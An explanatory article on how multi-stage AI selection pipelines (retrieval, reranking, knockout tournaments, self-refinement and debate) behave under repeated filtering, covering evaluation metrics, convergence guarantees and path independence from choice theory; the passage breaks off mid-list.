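# Whether AI choices stay stable under iterative shortlisting and repeated self-filtering

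## How a filtering pipeline works and what a stable choice means

Many AI systems choose in stages. For example, a research assistant that answers from the web, or a coding agent that writes twenty solutions and submits one, has more options than it can examine closely, so it discards most of them with a quick test and examines the rest more carefully. Some systems also repeat a step, such as ranking the same list again or having a model revise its own answer again. It isn't obvious that this repetition leads to a good choice, or even to the same choice twice.

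Suppose someone asks for the best study of how school start times affect teenagers' sleep. A database search returns 1,000 papers, which form the candidate pool, the set of options from which the system chooses. A scorer that needs little compute turns the request and each abstract into lists of numbers, then keeps the 100 abstracts whose numbers are closest to the request's. A large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) reads those 100 abstracts, ranks them and keeps ten. In a final call, the model reads the ten papers in full and picks one. Each step is a stage, which takes a pool and passes on a smaller, reordered or rewritten one. If more than one candidate survives a stage, the survivors are a shortlist.

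This arrangement saves compute by rejecting candidates without examining them closely. Chen, Pradeep and Lin (2025), in *Accelerating Listwise Reranking*, describe it as an efficient retriever followed by a reranker, a model that reorders the search results more accurately but uses more compute. In the example, the scorer that uses less compute makes 900 of the 999 rejections.

Working pipelines generally narrow a pool of candidates in stages. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) presents a search tool for the enormous text collections used to train language models. The tool fetches about 25,700 documents per query, keeps the 1,000 most similar and reranks the top 100. The entry described in *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) narrows 2,000 documents to 1,000 and reranks only the first 20. *Rerank Before You Reason* (Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, 2026) tests search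 agents in which a reranker orders 10, 20 or 50 results from each search and the agent sees five. Recruiters use the same design to screen people, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) notes that errors at an early stage therefore limit what any later stage can recover.

Losses multiply across the stages of a pipeline. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) reports a pipeline that searches a large registry of capabilities for the right entry. The correct entry reached the top 15 for about 56% of queries, and the reranker then put it first about 70% of the time, so the whole pipeline succeeded on about 39% of queries. The stages are still useful when the registry is large. As the registry grew, the accuracy of a model that had to pick from all of it in one prompt fell from 0.85 to 0.12, while the accuracy of the reranker, which always saw 15 entries, fell only to 0.70.

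### Judging one, two or many at a time

A language model can judge candidates one at a time (pointwise), in pairs (pairwise), or as a list in one prompt (listwise). These methods differ a good deal in how much compute they need, even for eight candidates.

| Way of judging | Calls for eight candidates | What one call lets the model compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | One candidate with the request |
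| Pairwise, every pair in both orders | 56 | Two candidates with each other |
| Pairwise, knockout tournament | 7, or 14 in both orders | Two candidates with each other |
| Listwise | 1 | All eight |

In pointwise judging, the model reads the request and one paper and answers whether the paper is relevant. The system uses the probability of a "yes" answer as the paper's score and sorts by it. The model never sees two papers in the same call, so the ranking makes sense only if a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every paper. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, call such calibration very difficult to achieve and unnecessary, since a ranking needs only relative order. Pointwise judging can also miss problems with the list as a whole. *RLPO* (2026) gives the example of redundancy, where five near-copies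 of one good study may take five of the ten places.

Pairwise judging removes the need for a common scale. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and because a model's answer may depend on which text comes first, Qin and colleagues gave the model every pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A candidate earns a point for each rival it beats both times and half a point when the two answers conflict. The number of calls grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 100 candidates would need 9,900 calls. A sorting algorithm, or a knockout tournament that eliminates the loser of each pairing, skips most of the pairs. Both rely on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A would beat C. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers may not follow this rule, although their sorting variant still ranked well.

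Only listwise judging lets the model compare a candidate with the whole pool. If the pool is too long for one prompt, the model ranks it in overlapping windows. A window of 20 that starts at the bottom of the list and moves up ten places at a time covers 100 candidates in nine calls. Models in 2023 often left documents out, listed some twice, refused the task, or ranked the same documents differently when they were given in a different order. Longer prompts have since become practical. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) show the model all 100 candidates and ask only for the best and the worst. After retries, they still had to fall back on the original search order for about one query in 15.

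How much the order of presentation matters depends on the method. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) rates this sensitivity low for pointwise judging, medium for pairwise and high for listwise. The medium rating covers a wide range of pairwise methods. Starting order can have little effect when all pairs are compared in both orders, but the result of a single pass of swaps up an existing list can depend heavily on it.

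The number of calls also doesn't always reflect how much text a method processes. Li and colleagues' best-and-worst method ranked 100 candidates in 50 calls but processed about 255,000 tokens (word fragments), because every call included all the remaining candidates. A method that compares three candidates at a time took 123 calls but processed only 69,000 tokens, though it ranked just the top ten.

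### Scoring a ranking and scoring a pool

The usual measure of a ranking is nDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first k places. It starts from relevance grades, which usually come from human assessors. The measure divides the grade of the document in place i by log₂(i + 1), adds up the first k results, and divides the total by what the best possible order would have earned:

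nDCG@k = DCG@k / ideal DCG@k, where DCG@k = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter because it cancels in the division, as *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes.

Suppose three papers, A, B and C, have grades 3, 2 and 0. The ideal order A, B, C has a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 0/2 = 4.26. A reranker that returns B, A, C gets 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 0/2 = 3.89, so its nDCG@3 is 3.89/4.26, or 0.91. A pipeline that takes the top item from this ranking picks B instead of A, the best paper, even though 0.91 looks like a very good score.

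The measure can also hide losses earlier in the pipeline. On one standard test, Ruckdeschel and colleagues scored 0.54 at k = 10 although only 39% of the relevant documents had made it into the 1,000. Queries in that test have a couple of hundred relevant documents each, so plenty remained to fill ten places. Losing the other 61% matters more to someone who needs the single best document, because it may be among them.

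When the candidates are a model's own attempts at a problem with a right answer, researchers use pass@N instead: the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct. *N-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard estimate. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the chance that a random k of them include a correct one is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging over problems gives the score. With five attempts and one correct, the values are 20% for one pick, 40% for two and 100% for all five.

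A selector cannot choose a correct attempt from a pool that has none, so the share of problems with at least one correct attempt is a ceiling on its success rate. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) tested a system on visual puzzles. A random pick from five attempts was right 46.4% of the time. Selecting by score, with two guesses allowed, solved 57.5% of the puzzles, about 95% of the ceiling, so better selection could have added little.

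More attempts make at least one success more likely, but only on problems where each attempt has some chance of succeeding. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is 83% for q = 0.3 and k = 5. If q = 0, it is zero for any k. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls the share of problems with q = 0 the candidate generator's blind spot.

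### What repetition can mean

Repetition covers several procedures, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

A system may judge the same pool more than once. In *Iterative Reranking as a Compute-Scaling Method for LLM-based Rankers*, Czinczoll, Liu and Betello run a listwise reranker repeatedly, using the order from each pass as the input order for the next. No items enter or leave the pool, so each pass can still correct mistakes from the one before.

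A system may instead judge a shrinking pool, as the school-sleep pipeline and knockout tournaments do. Li and colleagues also do this by removing the best and worst candidates from the prompt after each call and asking again about the rest. A mistake in this kind of system is final because the system never judges a removed candidate again.

The model may instead rewrite the pool between judgments, as in self-refinement. *Self-Refine* (2023) introduced a loop in which a single model writes a draft, comments on it, and rewrites it using the comments, repeating the last two steps until a stopping condition holds. The pool is a single text, and the basic loop has no step that compares the new version with the old one and keeps the better. Debate among models also rewrites the pool, since several copies answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own.

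*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) states the pass@N ceiling for selectors that work on a fixed pool, so it does not cover systems that rewrite their candidates. Rewriting may produce a correct answer that was not in the pool, or destroy one that was. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the share of problems on which at least one debating agent was correct rose over the rounds from 39.7% to 64.5% for agents running Qwen. For agents running Ministral, it rose from 57.0% to 59.3% and then fell to 53.0%.

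### Stability and quality

A pipeline converges when further repetitions stop changing its result. This is easy to check for a ranking or a final pick, but text requires a tolerance because a model can keep making tiny edits, such as moving commas, indefinitely. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, treat revision as a map R that sends version t of a text to version t + 1. An exact fixed point is a text that R leaves unchanged. An approximate one requires two revisions in a row that each alter less than 2% of the text and change the word count by less than 3%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures of change track stability rather than improvement, which they assessed with a separate judge.

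Drift takes two forms. The result may keep changing from one repetition to the next, or it may change with details that should not matter, such as a candidate's place in the prompt (position bias) or how the designer split the pool into batches (a failure of path independence). The second form can occur even when every run converges. For example, a reranker may settle by its third pass each time but choose a different winner whenever someone shuffles the input.

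Amplification means that a preference unrelated to quality has a larger effect after several stages than after one. Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of long and short answers, all equally good, and each stage keeps 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones. Long answers make up 60% of the pool after one stage, 69% after two and 77% after three. The same arithmetic would apply to self-preference, where a model rates its own output above equally good work from others.

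A stable choice can still be a bad one. Suppose a judge that always picks the longer text compares three answers to a question: a correct one of 100 words, a half-correct one of 200 and a wrong one of 400. The wrong answer wins each of its pairwise comparisons in either order and every knockout under any draw, and repeating the process gives the same result. The pipeline converges at once and never drifts. Strictly speaking, it doesn't amplify the bias either, because the bias is already total at the first stage. No test of stability would reveal that the pipeline picks the worst candidate.

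Something similar happens outside toy cases. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had three models debate in groups. After three rounds, majority accuracy had risen only a little, and unanimous wrong answers were more common than when the agents reflected without debating. *The Cost of Consensus* examined 100 hard arithmetic problems that Ministral agents solved when each corrected its own work but got wrong through debate. In 96 of them at least one agent had been right in the first round of debate, and in 56 a majority had been, but the groups abandoned those answers as they moved towards agreement.

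The literature contains three views of what repeated filtering does. The optimistic view is that repeated comparison finds the best candidate, because good options keep winning and occasional errors cancel out. Another is that the result depends on the path, so a different order, grouping or set of rivals would have produced a different winner. The most pessimistic view is that repetition entrenches bias, because every stage applies the same mistaken preference to the candidates left by the previous stage.

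Much of this disagreement is about facts. More comparisons can correct for a judge's errors if those errors vary from one comparison to the next, but they only make the wrong winner more secure if the errors all lean the same way. The case for path dependence depends largely on whether a model's preference between two candidates stays the same when a third is added to or removed from the prompt. Experiments can also test whether another pass over the same list improves it, and whether self-refinement settles at all and on what kinds of text. All of this matters less if the best candidate was among the 900 that the low-compute scorer discarded.

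## The case that repeated comparison converges on the best candidate

A language model that usually fails a hard problem may still recognise a correct solution when it can compare it with an incorrect one. The optimistic view relies on that ability. If a judge picks the better of two candidates more often than not, extra votes make each comparison more reliable and extra candidates make the pool more likely to contain a good one, so a system can use more compute to improve its accuracy.

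Majority voting, by contrast, can converge on a wrong answer. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that produces the right answer 45% of the time and a particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, the probability that a majority vote returns the wrong answer approaches certainty. A knockout tournament can still return the right answer, because candidates advance by winning comparisons, however rare their answer is.

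### The knockout guarantee

Chen and colleagues analyse an algorithm that needs only a language model. The model generates N candidate solutions. The algorithm then runs a knockout tournament with random pairings, prompting the model K times per pair to pick the better candidate. The candidate with more than half the votes advances, and a coin flip settles ties.

The guarantee applies to a single problem whose solutions are each either correct or incorrect. Each attempt must have a probability of at least p_gen of being correct, where p_gen is above zero. When a correct candidate is compared with an incorrect one, each vote must favour the correct one with a probability of at least p_comp, where p_comp is above one half. This must hold for every such pair, including a clumsy correct solution against a polished wrong one. The attempts must also be independent of one another, and so must the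 votes.

The tournament can fail because the pool holds no correct candidate, which happens with a probability of at most (1 − p_gen)^N.

If the pool does hold a correct candidate, pick one and follow its route through the bracket. Suppose its first opponent is incorrect. The correct candidate expects to win a share p_comp of the votes or more, and it can lose only if its actual share comes out at half or below. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²). If the opponent is also correct, the result doesn't matter, since a correct candidate goes through either way. The same reasoning then applies to the winner's next match. The route has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches, which is the number of rounds, and the chance that at least one goes wrong can't exceed the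 sum of the separate chances. Adding the risk of an empty pool gives

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

In a knockout bracket of 1,024 candidates, the best one wins if its own ten matches are judged correctly, even if there are mistakes in the other 1,013.

With eight candidates, p_gen = 0.3, p_comp = 0.75 and 32 votes per match, the tournament fails at most 11.3% of the time. The chance that no candidate is correct is 0.7⁸, or 0.058. A correct candidate must win three matches, and the chance of losing each is at most exp(−4), or 0.018, which adds 0.055. The tournament uses 232 calls, eight to write the candidates and 32 for each of the seven matches. The bound is conservative, because an exact binomial calculation puts the chance of losing one match at about 0.13%. Almost all of the actual risk is therefore that no candidate is correct.

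Few systems would use 32 votes. Suppose instead that one of the eight candidates is correct and that each vote is right with probability 0.8. With one vote per match, the correct candidate survives all three rounds 51% of the time (0.8³). With three votes, the majority is right in 89.6% of matches, and the correct candidate survives all three rounds 72% of the time. Five votes raise these figures to 94.2% and 84%.

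The number of votes needed grows with 1/(p_comp − 0.5)², so it rises steeply as the judge gets worse. In the worked example, 18 candidates and 56 votes per match are enough to push the bound below 1%. A judge that is right 55% of the time would need 1,382 votes per match.

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding candidates can raise the chance of a correct final answer without extra votes per match. Let p be the probability that a candidate in a given round is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both candidates are, or if only one is and the judge picks it, so the probability in the next round is at least p² + 2p(1 − p)p_comp. This is higher than p whenever p_comp is above one half and p is strictly between 0 and 1. With one vote per match and a judge that is right 75% of the time, the probability rises from 30% to 40.5% after one round, 52.5% after two and 65% after three. With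 a pool of 64 candidates, it reaches 92% after six rounds and 127 calls.

The guarantee also addresses the worry that losses multiply across stages. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 30% of the time completes the whole task about six times in a million. If it runs a tournament at every step, with 26 candidates and 74 votes per match, the overall risk of failure stays below 1%. That is not many more than the 18 candidates and 56 votes needed for a single step.

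### Leagues and other formats

A knockout eliminates a candidate after one loss, whereas a league has each candidate play several random opponents and picks the one with the highest average win rate. Chen and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for the league, provided that some correct solution has a higher average win rate than any incorrect one. The league can therefore still pick a correct solution when the judge wrongly prefers a particular bad one, as long as the correct solution wins often enough against the other candidates.

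But a league can also pick an incorrect solution when the correct one usually beats every other candidate head to head. In an example from the same paper, a correct solution A makes up 20% of the model's output, an incorrect solution B another 20%, and an incorrect solution C the remaining 60%. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. B's average win rate is 0.72 against 0.58 for A, so the league picks B. A knockout with enough votes picks A.

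Some systems try to correct for the strength of each candidate's opponents. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each candidate with four random peers and then fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that i beats j depends on the difference between their scores: P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ)). Losing to a strong candidate then lowers a candidate's score less than losing to a weak one. *Joint Consistency* (2026) groups this method with Elo ratings and simple counts of wins and losses, all of which turn many comparisons into one score per candidate without eliminating candidates during the comparisons.

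### Tournaments on real questions

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the knockout became more accurate as the pool grew but stayed far below 100%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, a mixture of two open models scored 45% with one candidate and 55% with 64. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantee doesn't cover questions that break its assumptions. When the researchers kept only questions where some but not all attempts were correct and the judge had seemed to do better than chance, accuracy in new runs rose from 55% to 80%. This is a fair test of the mechanism, although choosing the questions required knowing the right answers.

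Guan and Du (2026) provide more recent evidence in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. Three models (Gemini-3.1-Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B) wrote eight candidates for each problem. The problems covered five domains: two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (a test across many academic subjects), completing a legal chess move, and finding the best chess move. Smaller models judged the matches. In each match, five judges compared two candidates on different aspects, such as logical soundness, factual accuracy or calculation mistakes, and the candidate with more votes advanced. Every judge saw the pair in both orders, and the system assigned its vote at random if the two verdicts conflicted.

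This method scored best in 14 of the 15 pairings of model and domain. The exception was Gemini-3.1-Pro on legal chess moves, where taking the most common answer scored 99.0% and the tournament scored 98.7%. Some of the 14 wins were narrow. The closest rival has the same judges approve or reject each candidate separately. The tournament's advantage over it was statistically significant in seven of the ten pairings that Guan and Du tested.

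To see which part of the design mattered, they also ran the knockout with a general question, which solution is better, asked five times per match to keep the number of votes the same. The table shows how much this changed the results for GPT-5.2. Scores are percentages correct, except in the last column, which gives a chess engine's evaluation of the position after the move, in pawns.

| Method of choosing among eight candidates | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess move | Best chess move |
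|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 | 1.87 |
| Separate approval by aspect | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 | 1.86 |
| Knockout, general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 | 1.52 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 1.98 |

The third row is closest to the algorithm in the theorem, and its result is by far the weakest of the tournament results. Across Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.2, it did worse than taking the most common answer in six of ten pairings. For GPT-5.2 on AIME, asking the general question five times instead of once added less than three points, whereas asking about five different aspects added 16. The full method's success is therefore good evidence for comparing candidates on several aspects, but rather weak evidence for repeating one comparison. Chen and colleagues had also added variety by splitting the votes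 between two models, hoping each would compensate for the other's weaknesses.

### Do good candidates go out early?

An unlucky draw may pit two strong candidates against each other in the first round. Guan and Du tested for this by redrawing the bracket five times for every problem. Average scores moved little, and on AIME the results for GPT-5.2 stayed between 80.7% and 84.0%. They explain that most problems have several correct candidates, so losing one leaves others in play. But on HMMT the scores ranged from 36.6% to 40.9%, and the lowest only matched the score for separate approval. The winners on individual problems could also have changed even when the average stayed steady.

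When all 28 possible pairs of candidates were compared on legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, the candidate with the most wins was correct for 75.7% of problems, against 70% for the knockout. At least one of the eight candidates was correct for 80% of problems (pass@8), so the knockout lost ten points through bad selection, and comparing every pair recovered more than half of them. Guan and Du consider the knockout's lower accuracy a reasonable trade-off, since a random pick scores 57.3% and the knockout needs only a quarter of the matches.

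The tournament discards more correct answers when questions are hard. With 16 candidates per question from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 produced at least one correct answer for 28% of questions, and the tournament chose a correct one for 15.3%, a little over half of those it could have got right. The judges' majority favoured the correct candidate in 78% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. With those odds, a lone correct candidate would survive four rounds only 38% of the time.

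### When separate scores do better

The case for convergence usually assumes that comparing candidates is easier than scoring them. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *V1*, where models judged their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Judging solutions in pairs improved the success rate by up to 10% over scoring them one at a time, and it was still better when both methods used the same number of model calls. Models that scored solutions one at a time tended to overrate plausible wrong ones.

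Their method keeps a candidate in the running after a single loss. The judge rates both solutions in a pair from 1 to 10, and a wide gap counts for more than a narrow one. Every candidate first plays a minimum number of matches. The system then pairs candidates with similar records, as in a Swiss-style chess tournament, because a match between near-equals gives the most information about the ranking. Singh and colleagues warn that with too few comparisons, a candidate's place can depend on which opponents it happened to meet.

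Comparison can also improve the scores themselves, at least on some tasks. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had a judge mark both answers in each match of a knockout tournament, then averaged each answer's marks. With three Llama models as judges, this raised the average correlation with experts' marks from 0.405 to 0.475. The gain was largest on university exam answers. On machine translation, the largest judge's correlation was higher without a tournament (0.397) than with one (0.268). Answers that got past the first round had marks closer to the experts' on the exams but further from them on the translations. This difference is hard to interpret because those answers are not a random sample.

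*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) directly challenges the tournament. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts marked all 464 out of seven. The researchers then compared ways of picking one proof per problem, with o3 as the judge throughout. Marking each proof separately five times and taking the median beat both the knockout and the comparison of all pairs at every pool size. With all 16 proofs available, the proofs picked this way averaged 4.14 points, while an expert who always chose the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

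The tournaments did improve on the average proof, so this isn't evidence that comparison fails. The scorer that beat them did not always use less compute. It marked 80 times per problem, compared with 15 matches in a single knockout bracket and 120 when comparing all pairs. Unlike the tournaments, it had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem, and a version without them did significantly worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong scorer with rich context matters more than further comparisons.

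This fits Singh and colleagues' findings better than it first appears. Comparison helps when a judge has no fixed standard, because the other candidate gives it something to measure against. A marking scheme supplies a standard directly. If someone can write one, it may help more than any number of extra matches, but an assistant facing a new problem will often have no reference solution to mark against.

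### Racing, or waiting for the evidence

A knockout sets the number of votes for each comparison in advance, so a clear mismatch gets as many votes as a near-tie, and one candidate is eliminated even if the votes split 17 to 15. Racing, a technique from the automatic tuning of algorithms, drops a candidate only once there is enough evidence that it is worse than its rivals.

*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies racing to systems in which a language model writes programs for tasks such as packing bins, planning routes and scheduling jobs. It runs every program on five sample problems and then on one more each round. A statistical test checks whether the programs' rankings differ by more than chance would explain. Only if they do, a follow-up test identifies the programs that are doing worse, at the 5% significance level, and the system drops them. The race ends when the desired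 number of programs remain or when two rounds pass without a removal, so it may finish without separating the last few.

The researchers compared racing with successive halving, which removes a fixed share of candidates on a fixed schedule, and with running every program on the same number of sample problems. All methods had equal budgets. On new problems, racing had the best average rank in 8 of 14 combinations of framework, task and model. Halving came first in three, and a fixed number of runs came first in the other three. Running every program on the full set of samples never came first, since it used up the budget on too few programs.

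Racing ran more tests when the programs were harder to rank. In bin packing, the programs ranked the same on every sample problem, and racing removed about 93% of them at the first opportunity. In job scheduling, where rankings varied more between samples, it removed 46% at that point and ran programs on 19 samples on average. But racing used more samples than it needed in bin packing, where one would have been enough, and it ranked behind several simpler methods in one of the two frameworks that Nguyen and colleagues tested on that task.

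The same rule could let a tournament judge keep voting on close matches and stop early on obvious ones. But another vote from the same judge may only repeat an opinion, whereas running a program on another sample problem gives new information about the program. If the judge consistently preferred the wrong candidate, its repeated votes would count as strong evidence in a race, and the right candidate would be dropped.

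### Which errors cancel out

The optimistic case therefore requires errors that are independent and occur less than half the time. Independence depends partly on settings. If a model runs without any randomness, it gives the same verdict 32 times and the last 31 votes add nothing. Randomness makes the votes differ, but it doesn't correct a judge that is wrong more often than right. Suppose a judge votes for the wrong solution 60% of the time. A lone correct candidate then survives three rounds 6.4% of the time with one vote per match and only 3.2% of the time with five.

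Chen and colleagues expect judges to fall to chance or below on questions that depend on knowledge the model lacks, since comparing two solutions doesn't supply the missing fact. Guan and Du report match accuracies from 78% to 92%, but these are averages, and the theorem requires accuracy above one half on every pair. A judge could average 88% by being right almost every time on most pairs and wrong almost every time on the rest. Guan and Du suspect that a similar problem explains the weak results of their repeated general question, since five votes from one judge tend to share the same errors.

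## The case that the winner depends on how the stages are arranged

The arrangement of the stages can decide the winner even when every stage applies its criterion perfectly. In the knockout guarantee, by contrast, the draw matters only because judges make mistakes. Economists and marketing researchers have studied for decades how the arrangement of stages affects the choices of shoppers, committees and admissions offices. Their results show which selection rules a designer can safely split into stages.

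### Path independence

Write C(A) for whatever a rule chooses from pool A. The rule is path independent if, for any two pools A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

The left side is the choice from the combined pool, while the right side is the choice from the survivors of each batch. A path-independent reranker would give the same result for 100 abstracts whether it processed them all at once, in two batches of 50 or in five batches of 20. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several sets of axioms for this property and related them to standard conditions of rational choice.

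One of those conditions is alpha, which the economist Amartya Sen popularized. It requires that an option chosen from a pool also be chosen from any smaller part of that pool that contains it. If a paper is the best of 100, it should also be the best of any ten of them that include it.

For a rule that always picks exactly one winner, path independence and alpha both amount to following one fixed ranking. The proof is short.

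Suppose a path-independent rule picks x from a pool B, and let A be a smaller pool that contains x. Split B into A and the rest. Path independence means that x wins a final between the winner of A and the winner of the rest. Since x isn't in the rest, it must be the winner of A, which is what alpha requires.

Suppose a rule satisfies alpha. If we apply it to all the options, remove the winner and repeat until nothing is left, the order of removal ranks the options from highest to lowest. Let x be the highest-ranked member of any pool S. When the rule picked x, all the other members of S were still available, so by alpha it also picks x from S alone. The rule therefore always picks the highest-ranked member of the pool.

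A rule that follows a fixed ranking is path independent, because the best candidate overall is also the best in its own batch and the best of the survivors. Conversely, if a pipeline with a single winner doesn't follow one fixed ranking, some pool can be split in a way that changes its choice.

### Shortlists and cut-offs

Rules that keep several candidates are less constrained. They are path independent exactly when they satisfy two conditions. Alpha requires a shortlisted candidate to stay on the shortlist when other candidates are removed from the pool. The outcast condition requires the whole shortlist to stay the same when some of the rejected candidates are removed. In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2024) describe "competition filters", which satisfy alpha, and "attention filters", which satisfy the outcast condition.

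The two conditions together are enough. By alpha, anything on the shortlist for the combined pool A ∪ B is also on the shortlist for its own batch, so merging the two batch shortlists keeps every candidate that belongs on the final one. The only candidates missing are ones the rule would have rejected from the combined pool anyway, and by the outcast condition, removing them doesn't change the final shortlist.

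Conversely, path independence implies alpha by the earlier argument. For the outcast condition, suppose B consists of everything on A's shortlist and some of the candidates that A's shortlist leaves out. Since A ∪ B = A, path independence gives C(A) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)). Since B ∪ C(A) = B, it also gives C(B) = C(C(B) ∪ C(C(A))). Applying path independence with both pools equal to A gives C(C(A)) = C(A), so C(A) = C(B).

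A path-independent shortlist can also be described as every candidate that comes top in at least one of a set of rankings. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) attributes this description to the mathematician Mark Aizerman. A system could, for example, keep the largest study, the newest and the most cited. Splitting the pool into batches would not eliminate any of them, since the largest study overall is also the largest in its batch, and the same holds for the other two. *A Model of Choice with Minimal Compromise* (Vázquez Corte, 2016) describes this as the behaviour of someone who leaves conflicts between preferences unresolved and accepts whatever is best by any of them.

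Keeping the top k candidates by a fixed score is path independent too if there are no ties, because any candidate among the best k overall is among the best k in its batch. This rule also fits Aizerman's description, though less obviously. For example, a system could keep the top two of papers 1, 2 and 3 by taking the top paper from each of the rankings 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 1-3-2. This selects papers 1 and 2 when all three are present, and keeps both papers in any pair.

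Rules whose cut-off depends on the pool are less reliable. The table applies four cut-off rules to four candidates that score 10, 8, 5 and 1. All the rules produce the same shortlist at first.

| Rule | Applied once | Applied again to the survivors | Applied to the batches 10, 5 and 8, 1, then to their survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top two | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
| Keep everything within three points of the best | 10, 8 | 10, 8 | 10, 8 |
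| Keep everything at or above the mean | 10, 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the top half | 10, 8 | 10 | 10 |

The mean of the four scores is 6, so the candidate with 8 survives. The mean of the two survivors is 9, so the same candidate is then eliminated, although its score hasn't changed. This breaks alpha, because the candidate is chosen from the pool of four but not from the pool of two. It also breaks the outcast condition, because removing the rejected 5 and 1 changes the shortlist.

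Caliari and Petri study a family of rules that keep everything within some margin of the best score, where the margin may depend on the pool. All four rules belong to this family. For the top-two and top-half rules, the margin is the gap between the best score and the lowest one kept. For the mean rule, it is 4 in the full pool and 1 among the survivors. A rule with a constant margin is path independent.

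The highest score always survives a filter that uses the mean, but repeating the filter can still change the final choice if a later stage uses a different criterion. For example, if a model that reads the survivors in full would choose the candidate that scored 8, the final choice depends on whether the filter ran once or twice.

### How reliable stages combine badly

Path independence at every stage doesn't make the whole pipeline path independent. Suppose a small version of the school-sleep pipeline has three papers, a quick scorer that keeps its top two, and a model that reads those two and picks the better one. The scorer ranks the papers a, b, c, and the model ranks them c, b, a. If all three papers go in together, the scorer passes on a and b, and the model picks b. But if a designer first splits the pool into one batch with a and b and another with only c, then b and c win their batches,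 both reach the model in the final, and it picks c.

The combined process doesn't follow a fixed ranking, even though each stage does. In this case the split improved the result, since the careful reader prefers paper c, but it did so by giving that reader more to read.

In 2007, the economists Manzini and Mariotti proved in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* that every single-winner rule that doesn't follow one ranking has at least one of two faults. Either some option beats every other member of a pool head to head but loses when all are available, or the head-to-head choices form a cycle. The tiny pipeline has the first fault, since c would beat either a or b in a pool of two. It has no cycle, so a knockout that ran the pipeline on two papers at a time would choose c under any draw.

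Cycles appear in what Manzini and Mariotti call the rational shortlist method, which applies two criteria in a fixed order. The first criterion removes every option that another option in the pool beats on that criterion, and the second picks one of the survivors. In symbols, C(S) = max(max(S; P₁); P₂), where max(S; P) is the set of members of S that no other member beats on criterion P. The first criterion doesn't have to compare every pair of options.

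Suppose paper y is a small study of school start times and sleep. Paper x is a later study that supersedes y but is mostly about grades, and paper z comes from another team. The first stage drops any paper that another paper in the pool supersedes, so it ranks x above y and doesn't rank any other pair. The second stage picks the most relevant remaining paper, and y is more relevant than z, which is more relevant than x. Given all three, the system drops y and then picks z over x, which seems sensible.

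In a knockout that applies the same two criteria to each pair, the result depends entirely on the draw.

| First match | Winner | Final | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | x against z | z |
| x against z | z | z against y | y |
| y against z | y | y against x | x |

The paper that sits out the first match always wins. In the last row, y eliminates z because x isn't there to disqualify y. Then x disqualifies y and wins, although it is the least relevant of the three papers. No judge has made a mistake. A designer could prevent this by checking the whole pool for superseded papers before splitting it, because the check works only if the superseding paper is present.

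In a similar example from Manzini and Mariotti, an arbitrator rejects any allocation if another is better for someone and worse for nobody, then picks the fairest of those left. These two criteria produce a cycle even though each is reasonable.

### How to recognise a two-stage rule from its choices

Manzini and Mariotti also showed how to tell from a rule's choices alone whether some pair of criteria could have produced them. The choices must satisfy two axioms:

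- Expansion: if x is the choice from each of two pools, it is also the choice from their union.
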